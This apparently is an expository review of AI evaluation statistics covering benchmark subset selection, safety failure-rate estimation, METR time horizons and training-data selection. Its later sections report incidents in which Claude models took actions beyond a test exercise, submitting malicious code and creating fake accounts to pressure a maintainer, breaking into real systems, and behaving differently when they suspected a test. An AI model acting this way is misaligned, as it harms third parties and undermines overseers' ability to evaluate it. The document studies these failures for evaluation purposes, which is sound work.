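Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, selects whole benchmarks instead of questions, comparing rules for choosing a few from which a linear formula predicts a model's scores on the rest. One rule maximises entropy, which amounts to D-optimality, and another maximises the variance explained across all benchmarks, which amounts to A-optimality. A simpler rule, facility location, maximises the sum of each benchmark's highest correlation with any chosen benchmark. On 11 tables of public scores, entropy was never significantly better than facility location and often worse. The entropy rule favours benchmarks that the others predict badly, and these are usually little help in predicting the others.

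Smola's results also show that a criterion can be very misleading when it treats the fitted correlations as true. On a complete table of 57 subjects, five chosen subjects should, by the formula, have explained 92.1 percent of the variance in the other scores, and they explained 92.0 percent. On a table with two thirds of its scores missing, five benchmarks should have explained 76 percent, but the predictions were worse than guessing the average. No selection rule was significantly better than a random choice on that table.

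Smola tested on later models, and facility location still ranked at or near the top. But the selection rules compared all used the same prediction formula, so the test doesn't show that the formula is free of bias. The measure also understates errors when scores rise generally, as Smola points out, because it compares errors with the distance from the old models' average. If new models all score two standard deviations above that average and the formula predicts 1.5 above it, the formula appears to explain 94 percent of the variation while underestimating every model.

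In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predict the missing scores in a table of 84 recent models and 133 benchmarks, where only 23 percent of the scores are known. Their formula gives each model and each benchmark a general level and adds two factors for particular strengths. They tested it on 27 models, each time using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

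These figures are encouraging, but they understate the method's error because they count the scores it was given as errors of zero. If a model has 25 scores and ten are given, the median of all 25 errors is only the third smallest of the 15 real ones. A later model isn't necessarily stronger, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't report separate errors for models that beat everything before them. Each known score comes from a whole benchmark, so the method reduces the number of benchmarks that have to be run, but not the number of questions in each.

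In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) drop the requirement that all models have answered the same questions. They compare the text of models' answers to similar questions, place models with similar answers close together, and predict a new model's score from its five nearest neighbours. They exclude every model from the new model's developer to guard against near-copies, but their main experiments don't hold out the strongest models. On 18 tasks, with one question per task, the method's error was 13.7 points and the plain mean's was 29.2. With eight questions, the plain mean had the smaller error, 9.2 points against 10.9, because its error is mostly noise and the neighbour method's is mostly bias. A weighted combination of the two reduced the error to 7.3 points.

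## Replays of complete records: safety rankings and failure rates

Evaluators use safety benchmarks to rank AI models and to estimate how often a model fails. A subset of prompts can rank models well and still give a badly wrong failure rate. The broadest replay of safety records tests only the ranking.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Hofmann and colleagues' adaptive IRT method to six safety benchmarks, each with records of 29 to 82 models. They scored each response as safe or unsafe. In each of 70 to 100 replays, they held out ten models at random, fitted the IRT model to the rest, and ranked the ten from their responses to a few prompts. They compared this ranking with the ranking by safety score, the share of all prompts a model responds to safely.

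Their measure of agreement is Spearman's correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, then for ten models without ties

ρ = 1 − Σd²/165

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical. The table gives the average agreement for prompts chosen adaptively and at random. The last column uses the IRT formula to estimate ability from the random prompts.

| Benchmark (prompts) | Prompts used | Adaptive | Random, plain score | Random, IRT ability |
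|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (5,694) | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team (1,000) | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (100) | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology (1,273) | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| HarmBench (400) | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| SafetyBench (11,435) | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench, six adaptively chosen prompts typically put a model 1.2 places from its true rank, compared with 2.1 for six random prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues report a saving of 99.9 percent relative to running the whole benchmark. But with 38 prompts, random selection reaches 0.93 and the adaptive method 0.94, so the adaptive method saves at most a few dozen prompts over random selection. It also needs about 410,000 recorded responses from the other 72 models before it can choose any prompts.

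Random selection matches the adaptive method on HarmBench and overtakes it on SafetyBench as the number of prompts grows. With 19 SafetyBench prompts, the IRT-based methods reach about 0.71 and random selection reaches 0.46. The adaptive method and random selection are tied at 68 prompts. Random selection passes 0.90 at about 556 prompts, while the adaptive method is still below 0.90 at 3,000. The IRT formula works well on random prompts, so the problem must be the choice of prompts. One possible cause is that the discrimination of 11,435 prompts was estimated from only 19 reference models, so many of the highest estimates may be high by chance.

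Another of their methods picks a fixed subset of prompts that must cover all four quarters of the difficulty range. With 68 SafetyBench prompts, its agreement is 0.84, compared with 0.70 for the adaptive method. On AIR-Bench, where the discrimination estimates were more useful, the same restriction lowers agreement at six prompts from 0.88 to 0.84. Spreading prompts across the difficulty range thus lowers precision somewhat when the statistical model is good and helps when it isn't, as in Box and Draper's problem.

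Spagliardi and colleagues warn that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can refuse direct harmful requests and still obey malicious instructions hidden in a document. The benchmarks also measure different things. WMDP counts a correct answer about dangerous biology as unsafe, so a model can rank as safe because it knows little biology. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that a prompt's difficulty and discrimination depend on the group of models studied. Because they held out models at random, their replay doesn't test what happens when a new model fails in ways the reference models did not.

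### Why a good ranking is not a good rate

If every model failed ten times as often, their ranking would stay the same, so a perfect rank correlation is compatible with any overall failure rate.

The raw failure rate is especially misleading under adaptive selection, which favors prompts that a model fails about half the time. A model that fails 1 percent of the benchmark and one that fails 10 percent might each fail three of the six prompts selected for it.

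In principle, an evaluator could convert the estimated ability back into a rate, as tinyBenchmarks does for capability scores. But tinyBenchmarks' estimates were off by 3.5 points with 50 questions, even for models similar to the reference models. An error that size is tolerable for a score of 70 percent, but it would make an estimate of a 1 percent failure rate useless. Spagliardi and colleagues do not report estimation errors for held-out models' failure rates.

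Their fixed subsets also leave out prompts on which the reference models hardly differ. These prompts don't help rank those models, but they count towards the failure rate. Suppose a new model fails 16 of 1,000 prompts, and all 16 are among the 400 on which the older models differed. Its failure rate is 4 percent on those 400 but 1.6 percent on the whole benchmark. A subset can also underestimate the failure rate, which is more worrying. If the new model has a fault that no earlier model had, its failures may be concentrated on prompts that every earlier model handled safely, which the subset leaves out.

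Which model ranks as safer can depend on how many times each request is repeated. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models 10,000 times each. With a single most-likely answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. With repeated sampling, Llama looked safer than Qwen until about 1,000 answers per request, but after 10,000 it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests, compared with 64 percent for Qwen.

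These percentages are sensitive to mistakes by the automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm on 63 percent of requests. The figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 18 percent, so the judge must be more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. But a replay with one recorded answer per prompt cannot distinguish a prompt that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000 attempts.

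### Two failures among a thousand prompts

A small random sample says little about rare failures. Suppose a model fails 2 of 1,000 prompts, a rate of 0.2 percent. The chance that a random 50 miss both is

(950 × 949) / (1,000 × 999) = 0.90

If a random sample of 50 prompts misses both of the failures among the 1,000, the estimated failure rate is zero. Otherwise, the sample usually contains one failure, and the estimate is 2 percent, ten times the true rate. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure, the evaluator would have to run 777 of the 1,000 prompts.

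Evaluators can do better if they have some idea where failures are likely. Suppose a cheap classifier flags 100 of the prompts as risky. The model fails on 10 percent of the flagged prompts and 0.1 percent of the other 900, so the true rate is

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 1.09%

The evaluator draws 25 prompts at random from each group. The unweighted average failure rate is about 5 percent, while weighting the two groups' rates by 0.1 and 0.9 gives 1.09 percent on average. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for 50 prompts drawn at random from the whole pool. Tripling the size of that random sample would give about the same precision as the weighted estimate.

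An equal split is close to the best possible here. Neyman showed that the variance is smallest when the number drawn from each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its marks. That product is 100 × 0.30 = 30 for the flagged prompts and 900 × 0.032 = 28 for the others.

Online platforms use the same approach to measure how much of their content breaks the rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that reviews high-risk items more often and applies inverse-probability weights. New items without a risk score get the day's median score, so they can still be selected.

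The weights are correct by construction only if the evaluator set the selection probabilities. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) distinguish these known weights from modelled ones in *proxymate*, a framework used at Meta. An analyst has to estimate modelled weights when nobody knows exactly how the items were selected. In one of their cases, a scam classifier checked against human reviews, the reviewed items differed so much from the full population that weighting couldn't fully correct the gap. If the weights are unavailable, the evaluator can still report the groups separately. *RealCompanion* (2026), a conversation benchmark, calculates rates for ordinary traffic using only the 1,227 messages drawn without regard to difficulty, and keeps the 373 deliberately selected messages separate.

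### When the flagging rule misses a kind of failure

Suppose the classifier misses one kind of failure, such as harmful answers to requests in a language it handles poorly. The failure rate among the 900 unflagged prompts is then 2.1 percent instead of 0.1, and the true overall rate is 2.89 percent. The table shows the average estimate and its standard error, in percent, for four tests of 50 prompts.

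| Test | Flag works (true rate 1.09) | Flag misses a kind (true rate 2.89) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random, plain average | 1.09 ± 1.5 | 2.89 ± 2.4 |
| 25 flagged and 25 others, plain average | 5.05 ± 3.0 | 6.05 ± 3.3 |
| 25 flagged and 25 others, weighted | 1.09 ± 0.8 | 2.89 ± 2.6 |
| 8 flagged and 42 others, weighted | 1.09 ± 1.1 | 2.89 ± 2.3 |

The weighted estimate is still unbiased, but with the equal split it is now less precise than a random sample. The evaluator probably won't notice, because there is a 59 percent chance that the 25 unflagged prompts contain no failures, and the estimate is then about 1 percent with an apparent standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. One failure among them would raise the estimate by 3.6 percentage points. Finding no failures in 25 prompts rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above 11 percent in that group.

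The last row shows a compromise in the spirit of robust design. It is less precise than it could be when the flag works, but it does slightly better than random selection even when the flag fails.

A Swedish study of police reports shows the same problem in real data. The official count of hate crimes starts from the reports that police officers flag, and in 2022 experts confirmed 2,695 of these. Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025), in *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, trained a classifier on earlier years and used it to sample from all 1.46 million reports for 2022. They tried three estimates, each based on 200 reports that one of them labelled by hand:

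| Method | Estimated hate crimes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from each predicted group, weighted by group size | 4,618 | 263 |
| The same, corrected with predicted chances in the "no" group | 6,193 | 1,220 |
| 200 drawn in proportion to predicted chance, weighted | 6,051 | 548 |

The first method has the smallest standard error but is probably the least accurate. Its sample included 60 hate crimes among the 100 reports the classifier had marked "yes" and none among the 100 marked "no", so the second group added nothing to the estimate or its estimated standard error. If the third estimate is right, about one "no" report in 1,000 is a hate crime, and a random sample of 100 would contain none nine times in ten. Finding one in that sample would have added about 14,600 to the estimated total.

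Waldetoft and colleagues confirmed this pattern by drawing 10,000 samples from a smaller set of reports for which they knew the answer. The estimates from the first method formed two peaks, depending on whether the "no" group happened to contain a hit. Drawing in proportion to predicted chance had a standard error of 102, against 600 for random selection. But it occasionally produced estimates that were far too high, when a case with a very low predicted chance entered the sample with a very large weight.

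*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimate collapse even when the sample contains many failures. The remedy is to keep every item's selection probability from falling too low. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* does this by sorting questions into five groups based on how much a weaker model's answers disagree, then sampling the groups at rates that differ by a factor of at most about 1.7. On four benchmarks, this cut the squared error by up to 28 percent compared with random selection, while giving each question its own weight, as Berrada and colleagues do, did not beat random selection. However, these were capability benchmarks, where failures are common.

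### Searching for rare failures

When failures are very rare, even a good flag may not be enough, and several recent methods learn where to look as they go. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, note that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value takes about 10 million random runs. They tested an alternative on school mathematics problems, generating about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing names and numbers. It works as follows:

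1. Draw versions at random and see which ones the model gets wrong.
2. Raise the probability of the names and numbers that appear in the failures, and draw again. Repeat this ten times.
3. Mix the resulting distribution with the original one, so that no version's weight can exceed a fixed limit (ten, in one setting).
4. Estimate the failure rate from the weighted failures.

The method worked because the failures were concentrated. For one problem, 82 percent of the errors by gpt-oss-20b-low came from versions with the fraction 2/7. The method needed 156 times fewer runs than random selection in the best case, but saved no runs in the worst case, where the failures were spread over many versions. Most standard errors were around 1 percent of the estimated rate. The method also revealed differences that are hard to see in ordinary scores. On one problem, two models that were both more than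 99.9 percent accurate had failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 percent.

The experiment was itself a replay, since Kim and colleagues redrew answers from a stored set of 16 to 40 per version. They report savings only for settings whose 99 percent intervals contained the true rate 98 to 100 percent of the time. An evaluator testing a new model couldn't check how often the intervals contain the true rate.

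Angell and colleagues search among a model's possible answers to one request instead of among requests. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how much less (or more) likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. This comparison is rough for the rarest failures, because if a harmful answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance, 10,000 ordinary answers contain only one on average. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and shift effort towards partial answers that seem to be leading to a failure.

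All these methods need weights, and most need many runs or access to the model's internals, so they go well beyond selection alone.

### Failures that the pool never contained

A replay can only measure how well a subset recovers failures that are already in the records. Spagliardi and colleagues used English prompts and single exchanges, so no subset of their prompts can reveal a fault that appears only in other languages or only after an hour of work as an agent. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the records contain only its better behaviour.

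A classic method due to Good and Turing tries to estimate what testing has missed. It uses the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once, because if many kinds have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared yet. If 20 of 1,000 sessions each showed a kind of failure that no other session did, the chance that the next session will show a new kind is about 20 in 1,000, or 2 percent.

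*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid however often a developer checks it before deciding to stop. In tests on recorded sessions of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to be 95 percent confident that this chance was below 10 percent. That is weak assurance, since at most about a fifth of all the sessions contained any failure. Using an imperfect automatic labeller and checking some of its verdicts cut the trusted labels needed to 896 but raised the sessions needed to 8,943. Every true failure must have some chance of being checked, because a labeller that always misses one kind would make the limit wrong.

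The limit also applies only to the population that the sessions come from. Li and colleagues require test tasks that are either drawn at random from the tasks users will bring after release or linked to those tasks by known weights. In their experiment, the stored sessions already contained every "unseen" failure, so they could compare the limit with the true value.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) fits a straight line to the ten riskiest queries in an evaluation set and extends it to predict how risky the worst query would be among many more. This assumes that the rarest failures follow the same pattern as less rare ones, and the paper warns that the evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

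## Observation: measurements of frontier models in use

Unlike a researcher running a replay, evaluators don't know the right answer in advance when a new AI model is stronger than all earlier ones, or when it may behave differently in a test than in use. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, faces the first problem when it estimates the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. The UK AI Security Institute faced the second after an AI model attacked a real software project during a test.

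### Fitting a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Collect self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score.
2. Pay professionals to do each task against the clock, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If there are no reliable times, use an estimate.
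3. Run the AI model on every task several times and record each pass or failure.
4. Fit a logistic curve to the chance of success p as a function of the human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

5. Read off h, the time at which p is one half.

This is the IRT formula with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But the difficulty comes from how long humans take instead of other models' scores, and each AI model, rather than each task, has its own slope β. The fit weights each task from a family of n similar ones by 1/√n.

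The slope also determines the horizon at other success rates. In March 2026, METR's fit for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 put the 50 percent horizon at 12 hours and the 80 percent horizon at about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6.

### Where the tasks lie

If the logistic curve is right, the D-optimal design uses tasks of two lengths, which the AI model passes 82 percent and 18 percent of the time. For Opus 4.6 these would be about 55 minutes and 160 hours. METR had no task over 30 hours, and the fitted curve still gives a 37 percent chance of success at 30 hours. The region of interest extends further, since Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), lists a forecast of when AI models will reach 167 hours, a month of human work, as one of the project's main results.

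When there are plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, the task length at which a model's pass rate falls to one half, any reasonable falling curve puts the horizon in about the same place. When few tasks are longer, the estimate depends on the curve's slope, which short tasks help to set. Suppose a model passes 98 percent of one-minute tasks and 80 percent of one-hour tasks. The logistic curve through those two points crosses one half at 9.6 hours. If the model passed 99.5 percent of the one-minute tasks instead, the curve would be steeper and would cross at 4.3 hours, so doing better on the easier tasks would cut the estimated horizon by more than half.

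Alexander Barry of METR (2026) found this effect in the real data. He changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic formula predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, but AI models sometimes fail them, and fitting the formula to those failures flattens the whole curve. Adding more short tasks wouldn't remove this error, but adding tasks of 20 to 200 hours would reduce it a good deal, because they would show where success actually falls below one half.

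### How the estimates moved with the tasks

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15. It also revised 53 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks, so most of the new precision at the long end depends on estimated task lengths.

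| AI model | Horizon with 170 tasks (minutes) | Horizon with 228 tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. Since 2023, the horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. METR also changed the software that runs the agents, but this made little difference to the horizons of the three models it ran on the new tasks with both the old and new software. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says this naturally happens when one updates a task pool without rigid selection criteria.

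Barry's sensitivity checks in March covered the analysis as well as the tasks. The table gives his results for Opus 4.6, or for recent models in general.

| Change | Effect on the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| A different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that METR has published | 40% lower |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Rough correction for errors in the human times | 25–40% lower, but very uncertain |
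| A different draw of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way |

Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Leaving out the published tasks removes only about 15 percent of the set, and nearly all of the 40 percent drop comes from a few research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

The design theory in earlier sections took every x as known, so it ignored errors in human times. Barry estimates that 80 percent of single timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of the estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are probably shorter than recorded, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

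*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for people's failed attempts, which raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all task lengths by the same factor shifts log h equally for every AI model and doesn't affect the trend. An error that grows with task length would affect it. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, long tasks would look too short, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, though the January update shows that new tasks can change the trend too.

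### A bend in the middle and a gap at the end

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) replaced the linear relationship between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve predicted results on held-out task families better than a logistic baseline on all 12 measures, and much of the gain was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

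They could find the bend because METR's tasks cover that range at many lengths instead of the two that D-optimality calls for.

Kwa gives several reasons why METR kept the plain logistic curve. It is easy to understand, the full analysis repeats the fit about 300,000 times, and there are too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters for each AI model without too much variance. Nguyen and Fithian largely avoid this last problem by fitting one bend for all 26 AI models together. METR had tried a separate flexible curve for each model, which predicted no better than the logistic one.

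Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs of an AI model on the same task all passed or all failed 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. METR similarly reports that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours and always failed another third. In Wiens's terms, the remainder on individual tasks is very large, so an evaluator with a fixed budget would usually learn more from running a new task than from repeating an old one.

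By May 2026, METR was warning that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's ability. It then built harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

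At that rate, 27 hours would grow to 167 in about nine and a half months. At the seven-month doubling time METR first reported, it would take about 18 months. Both forecasts assume that difficulty keeps rising with length as it has so far, and Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same trend.

### Which tasks the pool leaves out

Some objections concern the kind of task rather than its length. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) points out that METR had only six tasks between two and four hours long, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all six, and that most were cybersecurity contests. He suspects that Anthropic had been cautious about training that skill. If he is right, topic was a confounder. Selection can help here because a task's topic is visible and METR can include several topics at each length.

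Kwa acknowledges that METR may also bias its measurements by mostly building tasks that current AI models can't do but might manage in a year or two. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 describes an extreme version, in which a developer keeps only the 30 percent of questions that one model got wrong. If errors were purely random, a new model of the same ability would answer 70 percent of those questions correctly. Real errors are far from purely random, but any randomness in the original failures makes later progress look faster than it is.

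The most serious gap is work that no program can score. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, also works best on tasks that can be scored automatically. The November update included more open-ended tasks, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the standard expected of an employee.

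Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that METR time horizons at 80 percent success are 33 times as long as figures from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those from inside Google. The METR horizons he uses were inferred from a different index of ability, so these ratios include the conversion error as well as the difference between test tasks and office work.

METR doesn't claim that its time horizon applies to all work. Kwa reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. He defends the small, tidy task set on grounds of cost and quality. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert labour. He also cares more about the long-run trend than about any one model's figure. His defence is reasonable for the trend on checkable software tasks, but no reweighting of those tasks can estimate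 the trend for work that the set doesn't contain.

### An attack during a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but no harm resulted.

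One such run is enough to prove that the model can do this, but the rate is much less certain. If the runs were independent, 9 out of 43 is consistent with a true rate of 11 to 35 percent, and that range applies only to this exercise and these settings.

UK AISI then replayed the scenario in simulation. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between UK AISI and Anthropic over whether the models improved because they were better trained or because they recognized the test.

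Recognition alone could produce it. Suppose, for example, that an older model recognises 20 percent of its test runs as tests and a newer one recognises 70 percent. Both attack in 40 percent of the runs they don't recognise and 5 percent of those they do, and each mentions its recognition in only half of the runs it recognises.

| Runs compared | Older model attacks | Newer model attacks |
|---|---|---|
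| All runs | 33% | 16% |
| Runs where the model doesn't mention a test | 36% | 21% |
| Runs where the model doesn't recognise a test | 40% | 40% |

The attack rate falls by half, although the newer model would behave no better in real use. Training that halved the rate both when the model recognised a test and when it didn't could produce the same first row.

Reselecting prompts by topic or difficulty can't distinguish these explanations. Both models receive the same prompts, so the comparison is already balanced on every property of the prompts. Recognition depends on the model and the prompt together, so the newer model may still recognise more of the tests within any topic. Concentrating on the most important topics could make the problem worse. Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that suspicion of being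 tested rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy. If a model recognises every prompt in the pool, the identification limit applies and no subset of prompts can distinguish the explanations.

### Recording recognition

The last row of the table gives the right answer, but it requires knowing when a model has recognised a test, and models don't always write this down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and found that it suspected a test in about 29 percent of transcripts without saying so in its reasoning. This is why, in the second row, comparing only the runs in which neither model mentions a test still makes the newer model look much better.

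A model's account of its own reasons can also be wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated, and attacked. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So "this is a simulation" may sometimes be an excuse for an action the model was going to take anyway. If so, sorting runs by whether the model makes this claim would partly sort them by its behaviour.

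Recognising a test therefore need not make a model behave better. It might restrain a model that expects to be judged, and encourage one that concludes nobody can get hurt. The second conclusion can be dangerous even when an evaluator has endorsed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier incidents in which evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet, and they broke into real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test.

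### Real use and varied cues

Evaluators could instead draw prompts at random from real use, which should contain fewer signs of a test. To compare two models fairly, they would have to give both the same stored requests. For an agent, they would also have to simulate the websites and files used in the original task, and the simulation can reintroduce signs of a test. Serious failures are also rare in ordinary work, so a small random sample will usually contain none.

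Searching all the records avoids that sampling problem, but the search can miss some. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases like its break-ins and found three. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. A second scan covered 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Many of these transcripts came from evaluations and training, so even a complete count would not show how often the models fail on users' requests.

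The most direct method is to vary the cue experimentally. An evaluator prepares two versions of each scenario, one with obvious signs of a test and one as realistic as possible, and randomly assigns them to runs of both models. If the newer model's advantage shrinks as recognition falls, recognition explains part of the advantage. If recognition clearly falls but the advantage stays the same, better conduct is the more likely explanation. An evaluator needs about 190 runs with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a cue halves an attack rate of 21 percent.

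UK AISI tried one such cue, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person unrelated to the exercise, but this did not lower the attack rate. Perhaps the model's belief about its target made no difference to its behaviour, or perhaps it didn't believe the statement, which is plausible given how readily it decided that people were simulated. To tell which, an evaluator has to measure both recognition and behaviour under each version. If a model still recognises nine tenths of the most realistic scenarios, any estimate of its behaviour in the remaining tenth rests on very few runs, much as METR's estimates of the longest horizons rest on very few tasks.

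## Training experiments: what chosen data can and cannot teach

An evaluator's subset only produces an estimate, but a developer's subset changes the AI model itself. What the model learns can depend on where the chosen examples lie. Suppose a developer trains a small predictor of the marks in the running example, where the true mark at difficulty x is 0.75 − 0.3x − 0.15x². The developer has plenty of examples, though they may cover only part of the range. If the predictor is a straight line, it learns a different line from each part:

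| Training examples | Line learned | Prediction for the hardest questions (truth 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half only | 0.775 − 0.15x | 0.625 |
| Whole range | 0.70 − 0.30x | 0.40 |
| Hard half only | 0.775 − 0.45x | 0.325 |

Given enough examples, a predictor that also has an x² term recovers the true curve in all three cases. The choice of examples then affects only the noise in its predictions. For the same number of examples, the variance at the hardest questions is 97 times as large when the quadratic is fitted to the easy half as when it is fitted to the whole range.

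Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed covariate shift, in which the inputs follow one distribution in training and another in use, while the outcome for any given input behaves the same way in both. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short proof that this shift does not change the best parameters for a correct model. At any input x, the average log-probability a model assigns to the outcomes is highest when its predicted distribution equals the true one, so parameters that match the truth at every x are best for every distribution of inputs. If no parameters match everywhere, training reduces errors at some inputs by allowing errors at others, with more weight on the inputs that are common in the training data.

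Shimodaira's remedy weights each example by the ratio of its density in use to its density in training. A developer can instead pursue the same aim by choosing a subset whose inputs are distributed like those in use. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) similarly concludes that when the model is wrong, a good Bayesian experimental design has to be informative, represent the test distribution, and avoid amplifying the model's errors.

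Large neural networks can fit almost any set of examples, which may make misspecification less of a concern, but the choice of training inputs still affects what they learn. The proof shows only that the true parameters are a best solution. If the training inputs leave a region empty, many other solutions fit the data equally well, and the network's starting parameters and training procedure determine which one it learns. Weighting examples can also have little effect once a network fits them all almost perfectly, because its errors are close to zero under any weights. Leaving examples out still changes what the network has to fit.

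### D-optimal fine-tuning

A language model's last layer computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one) from an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the preceding text. Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2025), in *FisherSFT*, treat the embeddings as fixed. The last layer is then a logistic regression with one outcome for each token in the vocabulary, and D-optimal design applies. Their criterion is

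log det (I + Σ xx′)

where x is an embedding, I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over every token position in the chosen sentences. The program adds one sentence at a time, always the one that raises the criterion most.

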